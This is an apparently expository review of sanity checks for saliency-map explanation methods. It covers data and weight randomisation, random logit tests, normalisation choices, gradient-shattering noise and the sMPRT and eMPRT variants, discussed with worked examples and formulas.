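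This is weak evidence, because they judged the maps by eye and counted changes in texture and intensity, which were the only changes for some objects. In the examples they print, the largest scores from the two networks differ by a factor of more than ten trillion, but normalising the maps removes this difference. They noticed that the size of the change varied between objects and suggested running the test separately for each class.

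### Changing only the class

The random logit test of Sixt and colleagues needs no second network. (A logit is a class score before the network converts it to a probability.) The tester keeps the trained network and the image, and compares the map for the correct class $y$ with the map for a randomly chosen class $c$:

$$s\big(\Phi(x, f, y),\ \Phi(x, f, c)\big)$$

In this test, the $z^+$ rule and its relatives gave nearly identical maps for both classes. Sixt and colleagues suspect that few people had noticed the problem because images in MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet usually contain objects of a single class. People have little reason to request a map for a class that doesn't appear in the image.

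A method can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Suppose a method ignored the requested class and always returned the gradient of the sum of all class scores. Its maps would change with the training labels but be the same for every class. Another method might draw the edges of the image and add a stripe at a different height for each class. It would pass the random logit test without using the network.

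Some real methods have a milder version of the second problem. Contrastive LRP subtracts the map for all other classes from the map for the requested class, and contrastive excitation backpropagation changes the rule for the final layer. Both make the maps for different classes less alike. Sixt and colleagues found that neither method removes the convergence in the layers below, and that contrastive excitation backpropagation would become insensitive to the class again in a network with more fully connected layers.

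An accurate method can also fail. If a network has two classes whose scores are exact opposites, the gradient for one class is the negative of the gradient for the other, so their absolute-value maps are identical. This is less of a worry with ImageNet's thousand classes.

### What a memorising network learns

Even a perfect method can fail the data randomisation test, because the test assumes that the two networks should have different maps. Suppose every image is black except for one grey pixel, and the true label is 1 if this pixel is brighter than medium grey. With shuffled labels, the network has to learn a function that jumps up and down as the pixel gets brighter, but it can still use only that pixel. An accurate map would therefore highlight the same pixel for both networks.

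MNIST is partly like this case. Pixels near the border are black in almost every image, so they barely help distinguish one image from another, whatever the labels. Both networks therefore have to rely on the middle of the image. A network can also use the absence of ink there, since a blank left side distinguishes a 3 from an 8. Integrated gradients with a black baseline cannot show this use of blank areas. It highlights the same strokes in both maps, even if the two networks depend on them to different degrees.

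Photographs have fewer black pixels, but the networks may still have a lot in common. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020), Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues studied the first layer mathematically, assuming that the images follow a Gaussian distribution and that the initial weights favour no direction. They proved that, after training on random labels, the covariance matrix of the first layer's weights is aligned with that of the images, which usually means that the two matrices have the same eigenvectors. These eigenvectors are the principal components, the patterns along which images vary independently of each other. The proof relies on symmetry. Random labels cannot favour one direction over another, so any preferred direction in the weights must come from the images.

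Real photographs are not Gaussian, but Maennel and colleagues found close alignment with both random and true labels on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Their explanation is that a patch of 3 × 3 pixels reveals almost nothing about the label of the whole picture, so the labels make little difference to what the first layer learns from it.

This information helps when training a network. Maennel and colleagues computed filters for three convolutional layers from the statistics of the images, without any labels, and trained the network on the true labels. After 100 training steps, its accuracy on test images was 40 per cent, against 31 per cent with an ordinary random start. Copying the three layers from a network trained on random labels worked about equally well. The later layers of such a network specialise more, and in some settings many of their neurons stop activating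 when the network is switched to new examples.

Shared early layers may explain why guided backpropagation still highlighted the digit, since its maps depend mainly on those layers. Nobody seems to have tested this directly. If this explanation is right, the maps reflect something that both networks learned.

A method can then still be rejected on the narrower ground that its maps, even if accurate, don't show whether a network has learned what it should. In the one-pixel example, the map correctly identifies the pixel but can't show whether the network learned the real rule or memorised a list of answers. Similarly, if the maps highlight the lungs both for a network trained on correct diagnoses and for one trained on random diagnoses, a doctor can't take highlighted lungs as a sign that a network has learned to diagnose. To find out whether the method itself is at fault, a tester has to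 know which pixels each network ought to use, and semi-synthetic tasks can control for this.

### The cost of a second network

Weight randomisation requires only a copy of the trained network, so Adebayo and colleagues could download Inception v3 instead of training it. The data randomisation test requires the training data and a full training run, and they ran it only on small networks that took 20,000 steps to train on the true labels. Padmanabhan and colleagues randomised the weights of three detectors that others had trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. For the shuffled labels, they switched to the smaller sonar dataset because training on COCO would have taken too long.

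The second training run may also need different settings. Many image classifiers learn from altered copies of each picture, such as shifted or mirrored ones. Maennel and colleagues left these copies out because learning to give all copies of a picture the same label gives a network some real information. If a tester leaves them out only when training on shuffled labels, the two networks will differ in more than their training labels.

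Recent papers on new explanation methods often report only weight randomisation as their sanity check, as in *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024), *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) and *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026). *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) introduces the checks as concerning both parameters and labels, but the experiment it describes randomises the layers of an image classifier in a cascade. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) adds a test that shuffles the pixels of the input image, which, like weight randomisation, requires no retraining. Label shuffling is still in use, for instance in *Sanity Checks for Explanation Uncertainty* (2024), which includes it alongside weight randomisation. These papers are too few to show how common each test is, but a likely reason for preferring weight randomisation is that label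 shuffling requires retraining the model.

For a model like BERT, a tester can avoid most of the computation by shuffling only the labels for the final stage of training, as Kokhlikyan and colleagues did. Both networks then start from the same pre-trained weights, so they could legitimately have even more in common.

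## When different weights should give similar maps

Weight randomisation may have a problem like the one with shuffled labels, where the same pixels can be useful to both networks. A random network hasn't learned to rely on anything, but it still computes some function of the image, and an accurate map of that function may look much like the trained network's map. In that case, high similarity isn't evidence against the explanation method.

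### Pictures with something to ignore

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, illustrate this with MNIST, where each image shows only a digit on a black background. A trained network has to respond to the digit, and so does a random network if it represents the image at all well, so the correct map may highlight the digit in both cases. Yona and Greenfeld suspect a similar effect in ImageNet, where a photograph often shows a single centred object that also determines the label.

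They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should ignore part of the picture. In one, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each MNIST digit. They trained one network to name the digit and another to name the addition, and both reached 99 per cent accuracy on test images. A network can only reach that accuracy by using one object and ignoring the other, so the tester knows roughly what a correct map looks like. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the relevant object, and their maps differed visibly from those of a random network.

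Yona and Greenfeld also paired small photographs. One photograph in each pair came from a group of five classes that included espresso and banana, and the other from a group that included baboon and payphone. The label was always the class of the photograph from the first group, which could be in either position. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 already trained on ImageNet until it labelled about 77 per cent of the pairs correctly. For an espresso paired with a baboon, the maps from the fine-tuned network were positive only on the espresso. The maps covered both photographs when the network had random weights or its ImageNet weights without fine-tuning. Both methods again gave these results.

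In another experiment, Yona and Greenfeld kept the test image the same and changed only the task. They deleted the bottom half of about half the MNIST digits and trained a network to recognise which pictures were damaged. For an undamaged digit, this network's guided backpropagation map clearly differed from that of a random network. The two maps had been nearly the same when the trained network's task was to name the digit.

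Yona and Greenfeld judged all of these maps by eye, from a few examples, and report no similarity scores. A few clear cases are enough to show that guided backpropagation's maps can depend on the weights, which is their main claim, but not that the maps depend on the layers that decide between classes. Nie and colleagues and Sixt and colleagues found that guided backpropagation mostly reflects the convolutional layers, especially the early ones. Training a network to ignore baboons may well change those layers, which would change the maps even if the layers above them had no effect.

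The paper also states the argument in causal terms. For an image $x$, it averages the difference between the trained and the random network's maps over the tasks $t$ that the image might belong to:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(\Phi(x, f_t) - \Phi(x, \tilde{f})\big)\, P(t \mid x)$$

Here $f_t$ is the network trained on task $t$. Yona and Greenfeld call the task a confounder because it influences both the trained network and the images in the test. In their causal graph, though, the task can affect the map only through the image or through the choice between a trained and a random network, so holding the image fixed already removes the confounding. The graph needs another arrow, from the task directly to the map, because the task determines which trained network the tester is using. The formula is correct once this arrow is added. The original experiments measured only the terms for ordinary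 tasks, and a difference near zero for those is little evidence about the others.

A method fails this modified test only if its maps stay the same on every task. Yona and Greenfeld concede that this may be too weak to distinguish between existing methods. Even if their objection is right, a developer still can't tell from the original MNIST maps whether a network has learned anything.

### Signs and scale

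Sundararajan and Taly object to the pictures as well as to the rank correlations on MNIST. The original visualisations of integrated gradients also dropped the signs, so a pixel that counted for the class looked the same as one that counted against it. When Sundararajan and Taly showed positive and negative scores in separate colour channels, parts of a handwritten 8 flipped from positive to negative as they randomised more layers. The trained network's map highlighted entire strokes, while the randomised networks' maps looked disjointed.

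Dropping the sign matters more here than for plain gradients of photographs, where the sign may only reflect the lighting. A negative integrated gradients score means that the pixel lowered the class score, and taking the absolute value removes that information.

The experiments that Sundararajan and Taly criticised appeared in a workshop paper by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*. A note in that paper refers readers for a response to the later "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps", which gives rank correlations with and without signs. Sundararajan and Taly accept that someone still needs to study how viewers interpret the pictures. They examined only integrated gradients on MNIST, and they claim only that the experiments had not shown the method to be untrustworthy.

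They also point out that the pictures don't show the size of the scores. As the randomisation progressed, the sum of the integrated gradients scores approached zero, because the network's score for the original class fell. Viewers can't see this if the software stretches every map so that its lowest score becomes 0 and its highest 255. But if randomisation merely divided every score by 100, a measure that included size would show a large change, even though the map would still highlight exactly the same pixels.

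Some normalisation is therefore necessary, and Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, argue against any kind that relies on a map's extreme values. They describe the original experiments as dividing by the largest absolute score. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, describe them as using the minimum and the maximum. In either case, a single pixel can set the scale for the whole map. Binder and colleagues divide by the root mean square of the scores instead:

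$$\frac{e_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} e_j^2}}$$

Suppose a map has 10,000 pixels, half with a score of −1 and half with a score of 1. A second map is identical except that one positive pixel has a score of 10. The table gives the normalised value of three scores in each map. It includes 0 to show where that score would end up, although no pixel has it.

| Original score | Min-max, first map | Min-max, second map | Root mean square, first map | Root mean square, second map |
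| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −0.995 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.18 | 1 | 0.995 |

Under min-max normalisation, the outlier pushes almost all the positive pixels down from 1 to 0.18, and the average squared difference between the two maps is 0.33, compared with 0.008 under the root mean square. Min-max normalisation also moves the zero point, which for these methods means "no contribution". For this reason, Binder and colleagues preferred the root mean square to the standard deviation, which measures distances from the map's average. They accept that scaling by the extremes can suit display, where the colours need a fixed range. Signed Spearman correlation is the same under all these normalisations, because none of them changes the order of the pixels.

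A similarity measure can also pick up structure that doesn't come from the network. LIME and KernelSHAP divide an image into patches of similar pixels, called superpixels, and estimate a score for each patch by removing patches and recording the network's output. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports that the rank correlation for both methods was low after randomisation on VGG-16 and on a vision transformer, but a correlation of edge directions stayed at about 0.86. The patches are derived from the image, so their outlines appear in every map, whatever their scores. Only the scores depend on the network, so the rank correlation is the better guide here.

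### Text, images and the new weights

Kokhlikyan and colleagues randomised the weights of an Inception image network and of BERT, layer by layer from the output down. They computed integrated gradients with and without the final multiplication by the input's distance from the baseline. For Inception, the maps without this multiplication looked random from about the third randomisation step, while the maps with it still showed the structure of the photograph and had about twice the SSIM. They recommend computing both versions to see how much of a map's structure comes from the multiplication.

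For BERT, both versions changed after the first step, and the median cosine similarity to the original explanation was close to zero. BERT represents each word as a long list of numbers. Integrated gradients assigns a score to each number, and Kokhlikyan and colleagues added these scores to get one for the word. They think the positive and negative scores largely cancel in this sum. They also think the numbers have no visible structure like that of an image, so the multiplication has none to carry over into the explanation.

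They conclude that saliency maps are more sensitive to randomisation for text than for images. This difference may come mostly from the measures, since they used SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text. Spearman correlation was close to zero for both. The result still shows that a conclusion about integrated gradients for photographs may not hold for text.

Randomisation can also make a map less accurate. On ten images, the average infidelity of integrated gradients (with the multiplication) was below 3 for the trained Inception network, but more than 12 million partway through the cascade. For BERT it remained close to zero throughout. Kokhlikyan and colleagues suggest that random weights made Inception's output less smooth. The integral is usually approximated by adding up gradients at a limited number of points, and this would be less accurate for a less smooth output. Part of the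 change in the map would then be numerical error. But infidelity is a squared error, so it also rises if the network's outputs get larger. Kokhlikyan and colleagues note that the effect depends on how the tester draws the new weights. They used only Xavier initialisation, a standard scheme that sets the spread of the weights according to the number of connections, so their experiments can't show how much the choice matters.

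In a simple ReLU network without bias terms, the spread of the new weights should not affect the normalised maps. Doubling all the weights in a layer doubles the class scores and the gradients but leaves the pattern of the map unchanged. This does not hold if the network has biases or connections that bypass a layer.

Testers also differ in which values they randomise. Adebayo and colleagues randomised the batch-normalisation variables along with the weights, but *Playing the network backward* left them at their trained values. It also did not randomise the projection that computes the queries, keys and values for attention in its vision transformer. A network that a paper calls fully randomised may therefore still contain much of what it learned.

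### What the lower layers keep

Cascading randomisation leaves the lower layers trained until the last steps. Binder and colleagues write the network before those steps as $f(x) = g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the trained lower layers and $g$ is the randomised upper ones. If $\phi$ doesn't respond to some pixel, no choice of $g$ can make the output respond to it. An accurate map must give this pixel a score of about zero both before and after the randomisation, and these shared low scores raise the similarity between the two maps.

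To illustrate this, they kept VGG-16 unchanged up to layer 12, redrew the weights above it five times and computed LRP maps for three photographs. The outline of a fish, the fingers holding it and a golf ball stood out before and after the redraw, while the lake surface and the grass remained irrelevant. These last two areas were already less relevant in maps that explained the output of layer 12 directly, which suggests that the trained layers had mostly filtered them out.

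Few pixels have no effect at all on the lower layers, so Binder and colleagues also consider strong and weak signals. Suppose a neuron in the first randomised layer receives a set $X_L$ of large activations and a set $X_S$ of small ones, where every large activation is at least $K$ times as big as any small one. The new weights are random, with a mean of zero. If the large activations make a positive total contribution, the probability that the small ones contribute at least as much is no more than

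$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\left(K\sqrt{\frac{|X_L|}{|X_S|}}\right)$$

For example, with 10 activations of 5 and 40 activations of 1, the expression inside the arctangent is $5 \times \sqrt{10/40} = 2.5$, and the probability for the totals is 12 per cent. For the average contribution per activation, which corresponds more closely to how bright a region looks in a map, it is 3 per cent. But a large number of weak activations can make up for their small size. With 250 of them instead of 40, the probability for the totals rises to 25 per cent.

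Binder and colleagues estimated these probabilities from the activations of three trained networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and found them rather low, partly because many activations are exactly zero (at least 30 per cent in most layers of two of the networks). The theorem concerns a single neuron, so the evidence for whole networks is that their maps look as one would expect from the theorem.

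How activations affect the map depends on the explanation method. In input × gradient and some forms of LRP, an input that contributes more to a neuron receives a larger score, so regions with strong activations tend to dominate the map even after the layers above have been randomised. A plain gradient is not multiplied by the activation, so the theorem gives no reason to expect its map to stay the same. Binder and colleagues suggest that a method's maps could change more only if the method were less faithful. This is plausible for maps of contributions but too strong for maps of sensitivity, since new weights can change what the network is sensitive to without changing which activations are large.

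Skip connections preserve even more. A residual network (ResNet) has connections that copy a layer's input past the layer and add it to the layer's output. If a tester randomises the weights $\theta$ of one such layer, and the layers above are roughly linear near the image, the class score splits into two parts:

$$\hat{f}(x;\theta) = A(x;\theta) + B(x)$$

Only $A$ depends on the random weights. If a method explains a sum by adding up the explanations of its parts, its explanation of $B$ stays the same. Smaller random weights tend to make $A$ smaller, so the two maps should be more similar.

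Binder and colleagues randomised one late convolutional layer of ResNet-34 and found that the scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes still correlated with the original ones. The LRP map also stayed largely the same. The part of the map that went through the skip connection hardly changed, while the weaker part that went through the random weights changed a great deal. A map that changed completely would have been wrong here. The result applies most directly to single-layer randomisation. Cascading randomisation starts with the output layer, so it would destroy the original class scores, though skip connections would still carry trained features upwards.

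Bottom-up randomisation, which runs from the input towards the output, destroys the trained features first. Binder and colleagues think this might partly solve the problem of strong activations, but they did not test it, and Hedström and colleagues say it still needs more experiments. Both orders end with the same fully randomised network, so the order can affect only the steps in between. It doesn't matter if a tester compares maps only before and after full randomisation.

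Once the whole network is random, trained lower layers can no longer explain the similarity between maps, but the image and the architecture are still the same. *Smooth Deep Saliency* evaluated maps with deletion, an estimator that removes the highest-scoring parts of the image and measures the effect on the model's output. Maps from a fully randomised network did slightly better than random maps. The architecture alone evidently gives a map some information about which parts of a photograph matter, so the similarity between an accurate method's maps before and after full randomisation need not be zero.

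### Two rankings that disagree

Binder and colleagues began their study because the randomisation test and a faithfulness test had ranked the same methods very differently. In the faithfulness test, they replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of an image, one after another, with blurred copies and measured how far the predicted probability of the class fell. They averaged the results over 1,000 photographs for each of three networks. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better than plain gradients, input × gradient and integrated gradients, but the last three methods did better under top-down randomisation.

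Part of this gap arises because preserved features keep LRP maps similar when only the upper layers are randomised. Binder and colleagues attribute another part to gradient noise, which lowers the similarity between maps regardless of their quality.

But the blurring test may overrate guided backpropagation, which partially copies the image and tends to leave out the background. In a photograph of a single object, blurring whatever stands out will usually lower the class score, even if the method would have produced the same map for any other class. The gap therefore shows that at least one of the two tests measures faithfulness poorly, but not which one.

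Binder and colleagues accept that blurring produces implausible images and that a different replacement would give different results. They defend it because it at least examines the trained network, whereas randomisation creates a network that nobody would use. This is a good objection to ranking methods by randomisation, but a weaker one to the test's original purpose, which requires a network without what it learned in training.

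They recommend using the similarity score only as a yes-or-no test of whether randomisation changes the explanation. A map that is identical for a trained and a fully random network is still strong evidence against the method, especially if it stays identical on tasks like the espresso and baboon pairs, where the two networks should rely on different things. Few common methods would fail this test, since Hedström and colleagues found that the explanations from all ten methods they tested, including guided backpropagation, changed to some extent.

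Among methods whose maps do change, lower similarity may come from greater dependence on the weights, but also from noise, the normalisation or the loss of features that the network still uses. Binder and colleagues propose measuring only the pixels to which the lower layers respond and leaving out the part of the explanation that passes through skip connections. They admit that these corrections would have to be designed separately for each architecture, which would make the test much less simple.

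Researchers still compare methods by how much their maps change. *Hidden Monotonicity* acknowledges the objections of Binder and colleagues and treats the test as a complementary diagnostic. However, it randomises only the last three layers of VGG-16 and describes the version of its method with the lowest similarity as performing "best". The convolutional layers all keep their trained weights, so an accurate map could stay much the same.

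## How noise distorts the test, and two repairs

Gradient maps of photographs usually look speckled, with high-scoring pixels next to low-scoring ones for no visible reason. Randomising the network's weights changes the speckle, which makes the maps from before and after less similar even if nothing else in them changes. A method can therefore do well in the randomisation test partly because its maps are noisy.

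### Where the noise comes from

In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied networks with one input and one output, so they could plot the gradient as a curve. Each hidden layer had 200 ReLU neurons with random weights. They computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the gradient drifted like a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar gradients. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next, an effect they call gradient shattering.

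It happens because different inputs activate different neurons. Suppose that each layer has $N$ neurons and that the weights have a mean of zero and a variance of $2/N$, a standard choice. For any one input, half of the neurons are active. For two different inputs, a quarter of the neurons are active both times, as they would be if coin tosses decided. The step back through one layer then multiplies the variance of the gradient by

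$$N \cdot \frac{2}{N} \cdot \frac{1}{2} = 1$$

and the covariance between the gradients at the two inputs by

$$N \cdot \frac{2}{N} \cdot \frac{1}{4} = \frac{1}{2}$$

The gradients stay the same size, but their correlation halves at every layer. After $L$ layers it is $1/2^L$, which is less than 0.001 for ten layers.

Skip connections slow this decay because they carry part of the gradient past each layer unchanged. In a simplified residual network, each layer reduces the correlation to three quarters of its previous value instead of half. With batch normalisation as well, the correlation falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{L}$, where $L$ is the number of layers, and Balduzzi and colleagues predict a correlation of about 0.1 at 100 layers.

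Smilkov and colleagues developed SmoothGrad in response to unstable derivatives, which look like a similar problem. As they gradually changed a photograph into a visually indistinguishable copy, the derivative for a single pixel kept fluctuating. They suspect that such "essentially meaningless local variations" cause much of the speckle in saliency maps.

The shattering theorem does not fully explain this observation. It concerns random weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect less shattering in trained networks. It also assumes that the two inputs have few active neurons in common, but two nearly identical photographs should share almost all of them. If 49 per cent of the neurons were active for both photographs, instead of 25, the correlation would be multiplied by 0.98 at each layer and would still be 0.72 after 16 layers. The theorem compares different inputs under fixed weights, while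 the randomisation test changes the weights and keeps the input fixed. Shattering is a plausible source of the noise in gradient maps, but nobody has derived the amount of noise in a trained VGG-16 from it.

### Why a noisy map looks sensitive to the weights

Computing a gradient map twice for the same network and image gives identical results, so its noise isn't random measurement error. The speckle changes only when the network or the image does, though a small change may be enough. A speckled map is therefore sensitive to the weights in a literal sense. But its speckle might change just as much after a tiny adjustment to the weights that left every prediction the same, so the change is poor evidence that the map reflects what the network learned.

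Binder and colleagues proved that the usual similarity measures cannot separate this kind of change from a meaningful one. For SSIM, the proof takes a few lines. SSIM is a product of two fractions, one of which compares the average brightness of two patches and never exceeds 1 in absolute value. The other contains the covariance of the patches. If the covariance is zero, this fraction shrinks to

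$$\frac{k_2}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + k_2}$$

If two unrelated patches each have a variance of 0.05 and $k_2$ is 0.001, their SSIM is at most about 0.01. Among pairs of maps with the same means and variances and non-negative covariance, unrelated pairs have the lowest absolute SSIM. Two maps of pure noise are unrelated, whatever the network. The same holds for Spearman correlation.

Changing the measure to a squared difference doesn't help. After division by the root mean square, each map has an average squared score of 1, so the expected squared difference between maps $A$ and $B$ is

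$$\mathbb{E}[(A-B)^2] = 1 + 1 - 2\,\mathbb{E}[AB]$$

This value is 0 for identical maps and 2 for unrelated maps whose scores average to zero. Binder and colleagues found that gradients and integrated gradients came close to 2 under top-down randomisation, which they call conspicuous and a possible sign of shattering noise. It may be, but they did not measure the noise separately, and a clean map that changed completely would also reach 2.

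They conclude that a tester can't separate the effect of randomising the model from the amount of noise in the maps. Many explanation methods have adjustable settings, and a researcher who tunes them to do well in the test may therefore choose the settings that produce the noisiest maps.

### How large the effect could be

An idealised case shows how much noise could matter. Suppose that the trained network's map is $u + n$ and the randomised network's map is $u' + n'$. Here $u$ and $u'$ are the parts that would remain without noise, and $r$ is the correlation between them. The noise terms $n$ and $n'$ are independent of each other and of everything else. Let $\sigma_u^2$ be the variance of the signal and $\sigma_n^2$ the variance of the noise, the same for both maps. The noise adds nothing to the covariance of the maps, but it does add to the variance of each, so the observed correlation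 is

$$\frac{\mathrm{cov}(u + n,\ u' + n')}{\sigma_u^2 + \sigma_n^2} = r\,\frac{\sigma_u^2}{\sigma_u^2 + \sigma_n^2}$$

Statisticians call this attenuation. If the true correlation is 0.6 and the noise has the same variance as the signal, the tester observes 0.30. Averaging $N$ maps with independent noise divides the noise variance by $N$, so averaging 50 maps raises the observed correlation to 0.59. The table gives the observed correlation for three amounts of noise when the true correlation is 0.6.

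| Noise variance as a multiple of signal variance | One map | Average of 20 | Average of 50 | Average of 300 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

These figures are hypothetical. The formula is for ordinary correlation, and SSIM and rank correlation would give somewhat different values. The two maps may also contain different amounts of noise, since a random network's gradients probably shatter more than a trained one's. In that case, the factor is the geometric mean of the two maps' signal shares.

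Noise can even reverse the ranking of two methods. Suppose one method has a true correlation of 0.8 after randomisation and as much noise as signal, while another has a true correlation of 0.5 and no noise. The tester observes 0.40 for the noisy method and 0.50 for the clean one, and wrongly concludes that the noisy method depends more on the weights.

In this model, noise can only pull a positive correlation towards zero. It can make a method pass that should have failed, but it cannot explain a failure, such as guided backpropagation maps staying almost the same after the top layers are randomised. The objection therefore has little effect on the test's original use, which is to reject methods whose maps don't change, but it weakens any claim that a method is good because its similarity score is low.

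The low scores that *Hidden Monotonicity* counts in favour of its own methods, for instance, could come partly from noise. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) makes a better case for its method, Ra-NEM, in which a second network produces the map from the classifier's internal representations. Ra-NEM's similarity score after randomisation was only 0.051. Noise is an unlikely reason for this low score, because Ra-NEM was also the most stable of the methods tested when the input changed slightly.

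*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* also concludes that Ra-NEM has not learned a shortcut such as outlining the object in the picture. This doesn't follow, because a second network that had learned to outline objects from the classifier's internal representations would also stop working once those representations became random, unless someone retrained it.

### Averaging the noise away

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks Revisited*, a workshop paper, proposed two changes to the test, and their longer paper of 2024 reports the experiments in detail. Smooth MPRT (sMPRT) borrows the idea of SmoothGrad. The tester makes $N$ noisy copies of the image, computes a map of each copy with both networks, averages the maps for each network and only then compares them:

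$$s\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Phi(x + g_i, f, \hat{y}),\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Phi(x + g_i, \tilde{f}, \hat{y})\right), \qquad g_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

With $N = 1$ and no added noise, this is the original test. Hedström and colleagues tried 1, 20, 50 and 300 copies. They summarised each method's results over the full randomisation as the area under its similarity curve. This area changed steeply up to 50 copies, especially for gradient-based methods, and only slightly after that, so they recommend 50.

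The size of the noise is less clear. Hedström and colleagues say they follow the SmoothGrad rule, which sets $\sigma$ as a share of the range of pixel values, but their printed formula, $0.2/(x_{\max} - x_{\min})$, divides by the range instead of multiplying by it. For an image with values from −2 to 2, a share of 20 per cent gives a $\sigma$ of 0.8, while the printed formula gives 0.05. The printed formula is probably a slip, but someone repeating the experiment would have to check the code.

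They ran sMPRT with seven methods on VGG-16 and ResNet-18, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs and randomising from the input layer upwards. SSIM rose strongly for gradient-based methods, including plain gradients and SmoothGrad. It barely changed for guided backpropagation and the $z^+$ rule, which have little noise to remove. The attenuation argument predicts both results, and they are the best evidence that noise had made the gradient-based methods look better than they were.

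But most of the difference between methods remained. The largest gap in SSIM between any two methods fell from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, a reduction of about a tenth. This is a crude summary because it depends on only two methods. The gradient-based methods may have lost more of their lead at other points in the cascade. Still, if noise were the main reason they did better in the original test, we would expect the gap to shrink much more. The remaining gap may reflect a real difference in how much the maps depend on the weights, or noise that 50 copies did not remove.

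Convolutional networks tend to produce maps that contain the photograph's edges, even when their weights are random. Speckle partly hides these edges, and smoothing brings them out in both maps. A higher SSIM under sMPRT can therefore come from these shared edges, which give little evidence about whether either map reflects what the network learned.

The result for SmoothGrad is a little surprising, because its maps are already averages. Hedström and colleagues ran SmoothGrad with 20 noisy copies and half the noise level of sMPRT. When sMPRT then averages 50 such maps, each final map averages 1,000 gradients. The two layers of noise combine to a level of about 0.22, compared with the 0.2 that sMPRT applies to plain gradients, so the test compares nearly identical procedures for the two methods. sMPRT applied to plain gradients is itself the same as the original test applied to SmoothGrad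 with 50 copies. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that their test blurs the distinction between such methods.

sMPRT also takes a lot of computation. VGG-16 has 16 layers with weights, so an ordinary layer-by-layer test needs 17 maps per image, including the original, while sMPRT needs 850.

### Whether the noise is part of the explanation

If sMPRT removes the speckle from a gradient map before the comparison, it evaluates a different picture from the one a doctor sees. Hedström and colleagues themselves say that noisiness is arguably a property of the method, and warn that removing it may make the results unrepresentative of how the method performs in use.

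The speckle may carry some information. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) computes maps over training images and smooths them with SmoothGrad, but leaves open whether the noise encodes real features of the trained model or only reflects the limits of the method.

For plain gradients, one can say exactly what smoothing does. The average of the gradient over noisy copies is the gradient of the average:

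$$\mathbb{E}_g\big[\nabla f_c(x + g)\big] = \nabla\,\mathbb{E}_g\big[f_c(x + g)\big]$$

With enough copies, the smoothed map is therefore the exact gradient of a different function, the class score averaged over a neighbourhood of the image. Predicting the effect of a tiny change to one pixel requires the raw gradient, including its speckle. The averaged function is probably better for finding which regions of the photograph the network relies on, because recognising a bird should not depend on invisible changes.

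The right version of the test depends on which maps people will use. If they will see raw gradients, the tester should evaluate raw gradients, but shouldn't count a low similarity score in the method's favour before ruling out noise. Running sMPRT as well gives some idea of how much of the score comes from noise.

A simpler control would compare the trained network's maps for two imperceptibly different copies of the same image. If these maps correlate at only 0.5, a correlation of 0.3 after randomisation isn't much of a drop, and the attenuation formula would put the noise-free correlation at about 0.6. If they correlate at 0.95, the same 0.3 means the map really has changed. The formula, as used here, assumes that the randomised network's maps are equally noisy, which a tester could check in the same way.

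### Measuring complexity instead of similarity

In Efficient MPRT (eMPRT), the tester randomises the whole network at once and checks whether the map has become more complex, without using a similarity measure. This takes only two maps per image, and the order of layer randomisation no longer matters.

Complexity here means the entropy of a histogram. The tester sorts the pixels by score into $B$ bins and calculates the share $p_b$ of pixels in each bin. The entropy of map $e$ is

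$$\xi(e) = -\sum_{b=1}^{B} p_b \ln p_b$$

where empty bins count as zero. The result is 0 if all the pixels fall into one bin, and reaches its maximum of $\ln B$ if they are spread evenly. The eMPRT score is the relative rise from the trained network's map $\hat{e}$ to the random network's map $\tilde{e}$:

$$\frac{\xi(\tilde{e}) - \xi(\hat{e})}{\xi(\hat{e})}$$

Suppose a map has eight pixels and four bins. For the trained network, six pixels fall into the lowest bin, one into each of the next two, and none into the last, as happens when a few pixels stand out against an unimportant background. The shares are 0.75, 0.125, 0.125 and 0, so the entropy is $0.216 + 0.260 + 0.260 = 0.736$. For the random network, each bin contains two pixels, so the entropy is $\ln 4 = 1.386$. The score is $(1.386 - 0.736)/0.736 = 0.88$.

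A positive score means the map became more complex, and Hedström and colleagues treat a higher score as a sign of greater faithfulness. They argue that a random network's output is more random, with the probability spread over many classes, so its explanation should carry less information. *REPEAT* (2024), which applies eMPRT to estimates of how uncertain an explanation is, gives a simpler rationale, that explanations of a trained model should be focused and those of a random model mostly random.

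Hedström and colleagues used 100 bins and tested ten methods on VGG-16 and ResNet-18 with ImageNet, and on a small convolutional network with MNIST and Fashion MNIST. They added random attribution, a control that ignores the network and draws every score from a uniform distribution. No method was best on all four tasks, and the rankings differed strongly from those of the original test. Guided backpropagation, which the 2018 experiments had placed below gradients and SmoothGrad, now came out above them. (By the authors' own measure of reliability, both revised tests generally did somewhat better than the original.)

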